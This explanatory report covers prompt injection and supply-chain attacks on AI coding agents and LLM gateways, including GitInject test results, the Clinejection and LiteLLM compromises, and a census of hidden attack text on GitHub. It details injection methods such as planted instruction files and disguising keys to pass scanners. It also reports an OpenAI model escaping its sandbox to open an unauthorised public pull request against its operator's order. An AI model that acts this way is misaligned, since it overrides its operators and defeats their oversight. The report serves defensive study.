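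The vendors' fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had left the Gemini agent's tools unchanged (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Anthropic blocked the one command used in the demonstration. Other commands could still reach the same information, but Guan did not attempt a complete attack after the fix. Anthropic replied that its review job "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which leaves projects that accept outside contributions to restrict it themselves.

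None of the vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. A project can lock its workflow to one version of a vendor's job and stop receiving updates. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that some users were still on a vulnerable version. Without a public notice, they might not have known to update.

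### A gap in Claude Code's protection

In June 2026 Microsoft described a fault in Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code job that resembled the one in Copilot. When outsiders could trigger the job, Anthropic ran the model's commands in a sandbox (a restricted environment) with secrets removed. But the tool that reads files ran in the main program, outside the sandbox. Hostile text in an issue or comment could make the model use that tool to read the Anthropic API key, and possibly other secrets.

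Two further protections should have stopped the key from leaking. The model normally refuses to reveal credentials, and GitHub's scanner hides text that looks like a known type of key. In Microsoft's laboratory test, the hostile text presented the task as a compliance review and made the model alter the key before writing it out, so neither protection caught it. An attacker could have received the key in a comment, in the job's log or through a web request, depending on how the project had set up the job.

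Microsoft reported the fault on 29 April. On 5 May Anthropic released version 2.1.128, which prevents the tool from reading the system files involved.

The gap was hard to find from outside. An AI model that Microsoft used to examine the running system found nothing useful in an hour. The researchers found the gap only after they gave the model the software's code and directed its search.

A separate Claude Code fault did receive a CVE number that month. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the tool for fetching web pages treated every page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as approved, including pages that an attacker controlled. Data could leak through those pages, as it could through the approved addresses in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 2.1.163.

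### GitInject's tests on live repositories

Each demonstration above used attacks that researchers had developed for particular products. Isbarov and colleagues tested more broadly with GitInject, software that creates a temporary repository, runs a real AI job on GitHub, submits hostile text and checks the result. They tried eleven attacks on five jobs built with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, another coding agent. Not every attack suited every job, which left 23 combinations of attack and job. In 15 of these, the attack succeeded with at least one model.

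The jobs ran automatically on outsiders' contributions, without a maintainer's approval. They used the vendors' published settings, except that the team switched Google's to a trigger that gives secrets to jobs started by outsiders' pull requests. Google documents this trigger with a security warning, so the Gemini results apply to projects that have chosen a riskier setting.

The hostile text was either in the title or description of a pull request or issue, or in a project instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. Projects use these files to tell an agent about their conventions. A pull request can add or change one of these files, and the job then loads the outsider's version as trusted instructions before the review begins.

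| Model | Attacks through a pull request or issue | Attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

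Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the middle column, but seven failed against both instruction files. One file made the agent reveal a token. The other stated that a separate team reviewed security code, and it came with new security code that contained a flaw. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but commented only on other matters when it was present. This second attack needed no secret and no command, and its only visible result was one missing review comment.

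Another attack used an issue to make Cline publicly list the owner's private repositories. Very long pull requests increased the project's bill in all four products, by an estimated $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7. That model resisted every attack in the table, but this attack only required it to do a lot of work.

Each attack ran five times per model, and on GitHub either all five runs succeeded or all five failed. Five failures don't rule out occasional success, because they are statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to 43%. Rewording the attacks made no difference in a small test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where all ten paraphrases of each instruction-file attack worked and all ten of each pull-request attack failed.

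Both instruction-file attacks on Claude Code also succeeded in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face. When the hostile text was in a pull request's description, token theft failed on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face.

Simulated tests would have missed most of these results. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 cases through three existing simulators. Of the 14 cases that succeeded on real systems, AgentDojo missed 10 and the other two simulators missed all 14. The simulators were not designed to reproduce GitHub's machines or where they store tokens.

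### Faults of the model and faults of the software

The same text failed in a description but worked in an instruction file in 10 of the 14 comparisons that Isbarov and colleagues made with the seven models that followed instruction files. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the surrounding software, which loads an outsider's file as if the project's owner had written it. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did not follow the same files. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the tests, did, so a project cannot assume that a stronger model will solve the problem.

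In other cases, the main fault was how the software handled secrets. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI all removed secrets from the commands the model ran but left them in the main program, where the model could still reach them another way. Developers can fix this with ordinary engineering, as Anthropic did for its file-reading tool. Google, by contrast, added instructions that rely on the same model that obeyed the hostile text to resist it.

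The software can also stop an attack that the model would carry out. In one GitInject experiment, an agent that repaired builds read a log in which a failed test's error message contained hostile instructions. When the team ran the attack from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they ran it from an outsider's fork, the job never started, because GitHub did not supply information that the job required. Only someone with permission to change the repository could therefore carry out the attack.

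### What the defences stopped

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrived by pull request. They also checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not store the GitHub token with the copied code | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 5 | 4 |
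| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| All three measures above | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All three measures, and only for trusted authors | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

Not storing the GitHub token takes a one-line change and had no downside in these tests, but it does not protect other secrets, such as the Gemini key. Removing Markdown files blocks the instruction files that the team tested. Some products also load instructions or tools from other types of file, and vendors keep adding new ones, so a project would have to keep updating the list of files it removes. When a project combined all three measures, two attacks still worked: a pull request's description could mislead the reviewer, and a long description could increase the bill.

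Running the review agent only on contributions from trusted authors stopped every attack, because all the attacks came from outsiders. It also denies automatic review to outside contributors, who are the reason many public projects set it up. A maintainer could instead approve each run. The team did not test this option, but noted that approval only starts the agent and does not make the contribution safe.

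Preventing the agent from merging code did not stop any of the nine attacks from reaching its immediate goal. The agent could still reveal a token or post a review that missed the planted flaw. A person would have to decide whether to merge, but might rely on that review.

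## How can a compromised review or triage job reach released software?

Having a person approve merges protects the main version of the code, but customers install a package that other jobs build and publish. If a job that only labels issues shares storage or secrets with those jobs, an attacker who compromises the labelling job may be able to alter the package without getting any change merged.

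### From approval to installation

The table shows the usual steps between a review and a customer's computer.

| Step | What happens | What an attacker could gain there |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person, or in some set-ups a model, signs off the pull request | A harmful change that meets the project's rules for merging |
| Merge | GitHub or GitLab adds the change to the main version | A harmful change in every later build |
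| Build | Jobs fetch the outside packages that the code needs, then compile and test it | Altered software made from unaltered code |
| Packaging | A job bundles the result with a version number and installation instructions | Commands that run when a customer installs the software |
| Publication | A job uploads the package to a public registry, using a secret | A release that skips all the earlier steps |
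| Installation | Customers' computers download the package, often automatically | Access to whatever those computers can reach |

### What the jobs share

Build jobs often cache files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. On GitHub, jobs that run on a repository's main branch share one cache. Until June 2026, a job triggered by an outsider's comment could write to that cache, and a trusted release job could later load those files and run them with access to its own secrets. A release job that did this was a confused deputy, because it used its publishing rights on behalf of whoever had written the files.

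Under the fix described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs that outsiders can trigger on the main branch can read the shared cache but no longer write to it. Jobs that start on a schedule or after a merge can still write to it, so an attacker who reaches one of them could influence other jobs through the cache. GitHub has also added a setting that limits cache access for each job.

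Tokens can connect jobs too. The trigger that supplies secrets to reviews of outside contributions also gives the job the main repository's token and access to its cache. If the job then runs the outsider's unreviewed code, that code has the same access. GitHub (2026) blames this mistake for several attacks on released software. Since June, the newest version of GitHub's tool for copying code into a job has blocked common forms of this mistake.

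Jobs may also share a service account, an account for software rather than a person, to sign in to other systems. A triage job that uses the release job's account has the release job's permissions, even if its own task is modest. In its security plans for the year, GitHub (2026) listed credentials with too many permissions among the recurring weaknesses and observed that attackers now target build automation as well as the software it produces.

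### Clinejection

The clearest case of an attack that reached customers began with a triage agent at Cline, the maker of an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a job in which Claude read each new issue and drafted a response. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands.

The job's GitHub token could edit issues but not code, and its only other secret was an Anthropic API key. But it shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in an issue's title could make the model run an outsider's code, and explained how that code could reach the nightly job through the cache. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the code every time.

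The nightly job held credentials meant for publishing test versions of Cline, but they also worked for ordinary releases. Cline was published through three registries. Two of them distribute extensions for code editors and tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a single extension. The third is npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. It ties a credential to a package, and Cline used the same package for test versions and ordinary releases.

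Khan reported the fault privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times without an answer. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. Cline admits in its *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) that it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm management page it used to check its work omitted the exposed token and showed no active ones. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

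At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged from the previous release, and the only addition was an instruction that also installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., so the altered package was the latest one for about eight hours.

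Cline required a maintainer's approval for its normal releases. The intruder avoided that requirement by uploading directly to npm. No unauthorised change entered Cline's source code, so a reviewer who read every pull request would have found nothing wrong.

The last step in this account is probable but unproven. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly job's cache between 31 January and 3 February, but could not tell whether the intruder had entered through the triage agent. The Hacker News reported that the attack followed the route Khan had described, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Khan did not publish the package.

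### How much damage it did, and what Cline changed

Neither Cline nor Khan says how many people installed the altered version. The often-quoted figure of 4,000 is best treated as an unconfirmed estimate. It appears in the title of a security vendor's blog post, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. That post also says Cline discovered its mistake with the token on 11 February, but Cline's messages to Khan give the date as 17 February, after the altered release.

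Rizwan describes the harm to users as low and reports that no user data was taken. An attacker could have done much more harm with the same access. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and the exposed credentials also covered its code editor extensions, which many users update automatically. Cline successfully replaced those credentials on 9 February. It later compared the releases published since December with its records and source code, and found no other unauthorised version.

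Cline's fixes addressed several links in the sequence:

- It removed the AI triage jobs, and will limit any replacement to reading, without the ability to run commands.
- Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the cache.
- Cline no longer keeps a long-lived npm token. GitHub vouches for the release job's identity each time, and npm accepts the upload on that basis.
- Each release now carries a signed record of the code and the job that produced it.
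- When staff replace a credential, they must test that the old one no longer works.

A signed record would expose a package uploaded with a stolen token, because no genuine job would have produced it. The record offers less protection if an attacker alters files inside the genuine release job. It would then correctly name the job and the source code, but the package would not match that code. The release job therefore needs to run without the cache, in addition to having a signed record.

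### The Codex labelling job

In November 2026, researchers at Depi, which sells software for finding such attack paths, reported a similar weakness at OpenAI. A job in Codex's public repository used Codex to suggest labels for new issues. According to *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026), the flaw let the researchers take control of how OpenAI's official npm package was published. Developers download the package millions of times a month.

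The evidence supports a narrower claim. Antipov's (2026) article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, separates what Depi demonstrated from what it inferred.

| Step | How far Depi got |
|---|---|
| An outsider's issue reaches the agent | OpenAI's public settings allowed any GitHub user to start the job |
| The agent runs the outsider's commands | Demonstrated in Depi's test environment |
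| The commands escape the sandbox and obtain two GitHub tokens | Demonstrated there, with a less restrictive sandbox setting than OpenAI's |
| The attack spreads to a more privileged build job through the cache | Possible only if the job had suitable permissions after GitHub's June change |
| An altered version of Codex reaches npm | Not attempted on the real package |

The most important difference is that OpenAI ran the agent in a read-only sandbox, while Depi tested the escape in one that also allowed writing. Nobody has fully shown that the escape, and everything that depended on it, would have worked against OpenAI's own job.

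OpenAI replaced the agent with a single call to a model that has no tool for running commands. Hostile text could still produce a wrong label, but the model cannot run an outsider's code. Antipov found no evidence that anyone had altered the official package, so Codex users did not need to install anything. OpenAI initially paid Depi $1,000 and was still considering the final amount.

The hypothetical last step also matters for Cline's repairs, because Codex already published to npm without a permanent token. Depi's proposed attack would have taken over a job that was allowed to publish, instead of stealing a stored credential. Removing permanent tokens prevents the kind of theft Cline suffered, but a project still has to control which jobs may publish and what can influence them.

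### When a model's approval counts

The attacker who compromised Cline bypassed the merge step. To get a harmful change into the source code itself, an attacker has to satisfy the project's merge rules, which often require at least one approval. Until recently, Copilot could comment on a pull request but could not give one of those approvals.

Administrators can now let Copilot's approval of a pull request count in the same way as a person's, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026). Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but this doesn't affect the merge rules unless an administrator turns approvals on.

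GitHub's feature is in public preview and is off by default. A company can forbid it everywhere or let individual teams decide, and a repository's administrators can restrict it to certain files. If someone adds code after Copilot has approved a change, the approval lapses. This prevents an attacker from getting a harmless version approved and then adding malicious code, but it does not help if Copilot wrongly approved the version it reviewed.

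A misled AI reviewer that can only comment gives a person bad advice. If its approval counts and the merge rule requires only one, the same error can get the change merged. Isbarov and colleagues showed how this could happen with an instruction-file attack that made a reviewer stop reporting a planted security flaw. They did not test Copilot, but according to GitHub's documentation, it takes its project instructions from the branch under review, as the jobs in those tests did, so that developers can try out changes to the instructions.

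Copilot also does not review some types of file, including those that list the outside packages a program uses, according to Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review*, a page from a competing vendor. A change to such a list can bring in a stranger's code. An administrator could use the file restrictions to require human approval for changes to these lists, the project instructions and the workflow files.

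In August 2026, GitHub also extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). A project that carelessly combined the two features might merge code that no person had written or read. The writer and the reviewer might also miss the same flaws, as models from one developer often do.

### Ordinary mistakes in review

A reviewing model can miss faults even when no one is attacking it. GitHub's announcement gives no miss rate for Copilot, and Cloudflare has published none for its own reviewers. Before counting a model's approval, a company would need to measure the miss rate on its own code, for example by adding known faults to test changes and recording how many the model reports.

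The merge rule determines how much the miss rate matters. Suppose a person misses a certain kind of fault 30% of the time, a model misses it 50% of the time, and their misses are independent.

| Approval required | Faults that get through | If an attacker can make the model approve |
|---|---|---|
| The person's | 30% | 30% |
| The model's | 50% | 100% |
| Both | 15% | 30% |

In this example, adding a model to a human reviewer halves the number of missed faults, but replacing the reviewer with the model increases it. Under attack, only the person's approval provides protection. The benefit of using both shrinks if people read less carefully after seeing the model's approval.

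### A pull request that nobody ordered

An agent can also act outside its permission when no outsider has tried to mislead it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed those instead, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, and opened a public pull request.

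The contest's organisers had written ordinary instructions for entrants and did not intend to override OpenAI's. The model still put the project's text ahead of its operator's direct order, which is what an attacker wants from a hostile instruction file.

Merge rules could not have prevented the harm here, because anyone can read a public pull request as soon as it opens. OpenAI closed this one quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

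OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents, including one in which the model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner. Each step of such a sequence can look acceptable alone, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. It also trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access.

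## What risks come from the software that connects the models?

An attacker can take data from a chain without manipulating any of its models, because ordinary software runs the stages, holds their access keys and records what they exchange. An orchestration framework, such as LangChain, starts each stage and passes on its output. A gateway, such as LiteLLM, forwards each model call to its supplier, so developers can use many suppliers' models through one interface. Connectors link the chain to business systems such as Salesforce and Gmail. Logs record each step so engineers can find faults and managers can track costs.

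| Component | What it usually stores | What one compromise could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration framework | Each stage's instructions, the hand-offs and saved conversations | Everything that passes between stages, and any secret the program can read |
| Gateway | Keys for every model supplier, and often the text of each call | The use of every supplier at the company's expense, and the data sent to each model |
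| Connector | Access tokens for business systems | Whatever each token permits, such as reading customer records or a mailbox |
| Log | Copies of inputs, outputs and tool results | Customer data from many past conversations, and any secret recorded by mistake |

The keys and tokens in these components, like the secrets in a code-review job, usually still work after someone copies them, so a thief can use them to contact the model supplier or business system directly.

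### How Drift's connections opened other companies' data

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, sold by the sales software firm Salesloft. Companies could connect it to their Salesforce accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another without knowing the user's password. Salesforce gave Drift an access token to present with each request, and a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expired.

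From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to enter many of these Salesforce accounts, according to Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder exported large amounts of data, including customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google believes the main aim was to collect these credentials. Support cases are a likely place to find them because people sometimes paste passwords into requests for help.

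The stolen tokens were valid, so Salesforce answered the intruder's requests as it would have answered Drift's. The intruder did not need to deceive a model or exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The requests did not pass through the chat agent, so an intent classifier or checking model could not have stopped them.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also reports hundreds of compromised customers. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, by contrast, were researchers' demonstrations with no confirmed victims.

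On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised. They wrote while the investigation was under way and did not explain how the intruder had obtained the tokens.

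### LiteLLM, a gateway shared by every stage

A gateway can hold the keys for every model in a chain, whereas a connector token gives access to one business system. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an attacker who takes over a LiteLLM gateway can obtain its administrator key, its database password and the keys for every configured model supplier. The gateway encrypts the supplier keys in its database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same machine. If the gateway also connects agents to tools, the attacker can obtain the credentials for those tools too.

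In 2026 attackers twice published altered versions of LiteLLM. The first attack began at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, when someone uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both contained code that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. Version 1.82.8 ran this code whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

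LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and published a breakdown: 1 hour 19 minutes until a user reported the package, and 1 hour 12 minutes from then until PyPI quarantined it.

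During that time, people and automated jobs downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installs were unpinned, meaning they fetched the newest version instead of a fixed one. Some companies may have received the package without choosing it, because other AI tools install LiteLLM automatically.

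Download counts do not show how many companies lost data, since one company's jobs can download a package many times. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). But SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed during a five-day collection run before the altered LiteLLM packages appeared. On that analysis, only about 125 of some 2,500 organisations were first exposed once the packages were available, so the larger figure describes the wider campaign and overstates the packages' reach.

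LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used in its build pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) identify three mistakes that contributed: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, that environment contained permanent publishing credentials, and the pipeline did not pin its version of Trivy. The compromised scanner could therefore read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, much as the intruder did with Cline's package on npm. Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run bundle of the gateway and the packages it needs, were safe because the image used pinned versions.

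### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build pipeline, began signing its container images and stopped using a permanent token to publish to PyPI. These changes addressed the first attack but did not prevent the second. On 21 October, the project's own pipeline built, signed and published an altered version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the alteration.

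The attack started with a leaked master key to an experimental LiteLLM agent service. In May, a configuration file containing the key had gone into a public repository. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), drawing on LiteLLM's final analysis, reports that staff noticed the error and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the service and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. That token gave access to every LiteLLM repository, and the attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers.

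Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its release rules so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. This two-person rule offered little protection because the attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

The package was on PyPI for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. This time the official container images were also affected. Using them had protected companies in March, but in October it protected only those that had pinned an earlier version. LiteLLM's private release for enterprise customers was unaffected.

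The altered package also tried to read the gateway's table of stored supplier keys. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals with such access can run models on the victim's account at the victim's expense.

### Flaws and failures in the gateway itself

An attacker may be able to exploit an existing flaw in the gateway instead of altering its package. CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in the LiteLLM code that checks whether a caller's key is valid. LiteLLM (2026) fixed it in version 1.83.7. Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media (2026). The article also quotes a recommendation that companies assess any component with this much authority as strictly as a system built to store secrets.

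A failure in a shared gateway can also stop several stages at once. In September 2026, one customer's LiteLLM servers repeatedly ran out of memory. A code change meant to mask credentials in the records of failed model calls had made those records roughly double in size with each retry. The fault caused an outage only because the model supplier kept failing while another part of the system was unreachable. The customer's systems returned thousands of errors while the gateway was down. Using models from different suppliers would not have kept the chain running, because every call depended on the gateway.

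### How LangChain treated a model's output as program data

An orchestration framework often saves a conversation or streams it between parts of a program. To do this, it converts the program's objects into text and later rebuilds them, a process called serialisation. An object might be a message, a prompt template or a reference to a secret. Creating some kinds of object can also make the program open a file or contact a website.

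LangChain identified its own objects in saved text by a special marker. Ordinary data could contain the same marker, and the function that saved the data failed to label such data as ordinary. When LangChain loaded the text again, it checked only the data's form, which an outsider could copy, and rebuilt the data as one of its own objects.

A model could supply such data. Its response contains the answer and extra fields describing the response. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, which reproduces LangChain's advisory, identifies these fields as the most common route of attack. Prompt injection could influence their contents, and some of LangChain's streaming functions then saved and reloaded them automatically, so a company could be vulnerable even if it loaded only data that its own software had saved.

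By default, a rebuilt object could fetch a secret from the program's environment, such as the key for a model supplier. An attacker could also make LangChain create certain objects that contacted a network or used files. LangChain already limited these to types from its own approved packages, so the attacker could not create just any object.

OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) says the flaw was published on 23 December 2025 and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) includes a rating from the US standards agency NIST that works out at 8.2, because NIST assumed that the direct harm would stay within the vulnerable software. The security company Cyata, whose researcher found the flaw, stresses that it was in LangChain's core library rather than an optional add-on. The advisory does not report an attack on a real company.

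LangChain versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fixed the flaw. They label ordinary data correctly when saving it. By default, they also rebuild only a limited set of objects and no longer read secrets from the environment while doing so.

### What the logs collect

Logs help a company investigate an attack. In the Drift case, the intruder deleted the query jobs but could not remove Salesforce's logs, so victims could still check them for signs of theft. But full logs also give an attacker another place to find private data.

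Logs can even collect secrets that no model received. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that one of its logging features could record the keys that callers used to identify themselves. This happened when a company's custom guardrail, a check on model calls, returned the complete request as its result, which LiteLLM then logged with the keys in readable form. Administrators could see the keys in spending records, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see them there.

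Help Net Security describes another possible leak. LiteLLM had found that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in the text it sent through the gateway, so a gateway that logged the text would also store the token. LiteLLM initially suspected that the October attacker had found tokens this way, but in its final analysis it traced the attack to the unrevoked master key.

### Counting the copies of one customer record

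A chain also creates copies of private data even when it works as designed. Suppose a customer asks about an order, and the chain sends the same customer record to three models: an intent classifier and a checking model from supplier A, and an answering model from supplier B. The framework and gateway each log the full text of every call, and in this example each supplier also keeps a copy. In practice, how long a supplier keeps the text depends on its terms and settings.

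| Where the copy is | Classify | Answer | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework's log | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gateway's log | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Supplier A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Supplier B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All places | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

One question therefore creates nine copies of the record in four places, in addition to the original in the customer database. A single model call with the same logging would create three. If the checking model rejects the draft and the chain repeats the answer and check stages, the total rises to 15. These counts exclude any copies the models create by quoting the record in their outputs.

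If the company runs the framework and gateway itself, it controls two of the four places that hold copies of the customer's record. If it pays outside firms to store the framework and gateway logs, four other organisations may hold the customer's data. An attacker with access to any one of them could read the record, even if the original database remains secure. Deleting the record from the database does not delete the copies, so the company has to know about all of them to honour a customer's request for deletion.

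Some of the copies are unnecessary. The classifier can usually sort a message without the customer record, and withholding the record at that stage would reduce the number of copies from nine to six. If the gateway also logged only the time, model and cost of each call, four would remain.

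## How common are these attacks, and how often do they work?

Researchers' demonstrations, such as EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and PromptPwnd, prove that an attack works on a real product, but not that anyone else has tried it. Counts of real-world attempts, meaning hostile text that someone placed where a real system could read it, show what attackers want and whom they target, but seldom whether the attempts worked. Confirmed losses are the best evidence of harm, but they leave out victims who never noticed the attack or never reported it.

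Most of the attacks on models described so far are demonstrations. The largest confirmed losses, through Drift and LiteLLM, did not depend on deceiving a model, and nobody has confirmed whether Cline's altered release depended on it.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

The largest count of attempted attacks against agents on GitHub is *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026). Nakibly and Babo, who work for the security company Radware, searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display but that an agent receives. They collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million items. The rest, including comments, came from a public archive and extended the search back to August 2025.

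About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it notes to human editors or leftovers from software tools. One model screened these items and a stronger one rechecked those the first had flagged, which left 13,141. In 60% of those, the hidden text came from the project's own form for new issues or pull requests, which GitHub copies into every submission. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 items themselves and confirmed 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI, about 16 per million items.

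| Purpose of the hidden text | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | One agent claims an issue so that others skip it |
| Steer what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request that an AI reviewer comment in Japanese |
| Restrict or expose contributors' agents | 345 | 15% | A rule that agents leave one part of a form to a person |
| Attack someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | A false claim that an issue has already passed review |

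The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reading by hand showed that only 32 of them were. The model had put the other 11 real attacks under a different label. A company that relied on such a model to count attacks on its own chain could overestimate them many times over and still miss about a quarter of the real ones.

Nineteen of the 43 attacks were attempts to steal an agent's secrets. Eight were attempts to forge its verdict, for example by getting a triage agent to let an issue through. The other 16 were attempts to use the agent for an unrelated task. Eleven of those were copies of one bait issue, in which an account asked any agent that picked up the work to promote the account's other projects. In another case, a small game's chatbot passed players' feature requests to a coding agent, and one request contained a hidden reward for the player who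 sent it.

### Who receives the attacks

The overall rate of one attack in 3.3 million items is a poor guide to the risk for any particular project. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, a search software company. Google's Gemini CLI repository, where Daelman had found the PromptPwnd fault, received four attacks between March and August 2026, while most small projects received none.

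The attackers mainly targeted agents that the projects ran themselves. Of the 24 attacks on these agents, 17 were aimed at triage, five at build jobs and two at code review. Nine attacks named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the project's workflow files.

Some of the attackers may have been researchers. Six attacks directed data to services that security testers often use to prove that an attack ran, and several targets pay rewards for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo excluded tests that were clearly labelled and harmless, but kept these six because such services can receive real secrets. The attackers' accounts had a median age of 2.8 years, which fits a researcher and a criminal with an established identity equally well.

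On 10 November, 34 of the 43 hidden texts were still online and unchanged. Only one of the attacked projects had deleted the item. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but closing an issue leaves its text in place, where an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

Attacks were rarer still in README files, the introductory pages that a project's maintainers write. Among the two million most popular repositories, four had a README containing an attack on visitors' agents, with only two different texts among them. One was an instruction for any model reading it to buy a certain digital token. A further search of 250,000 new repositories found no attacks.

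The census covers only hidden text, so its count of 43 attacks is a minimum. It leaves out attacks in visible text, such as the issue and pull request titles used against Cline's triage agent and Anthropic's security reviewer. It also leaves out project instruction files, and attacks through those files worked against seven of the nine models in GitInject's tests. No one established whether the agents reached by the 43 attacks followed the instructions in them.

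### A channel that outsiders could imitate

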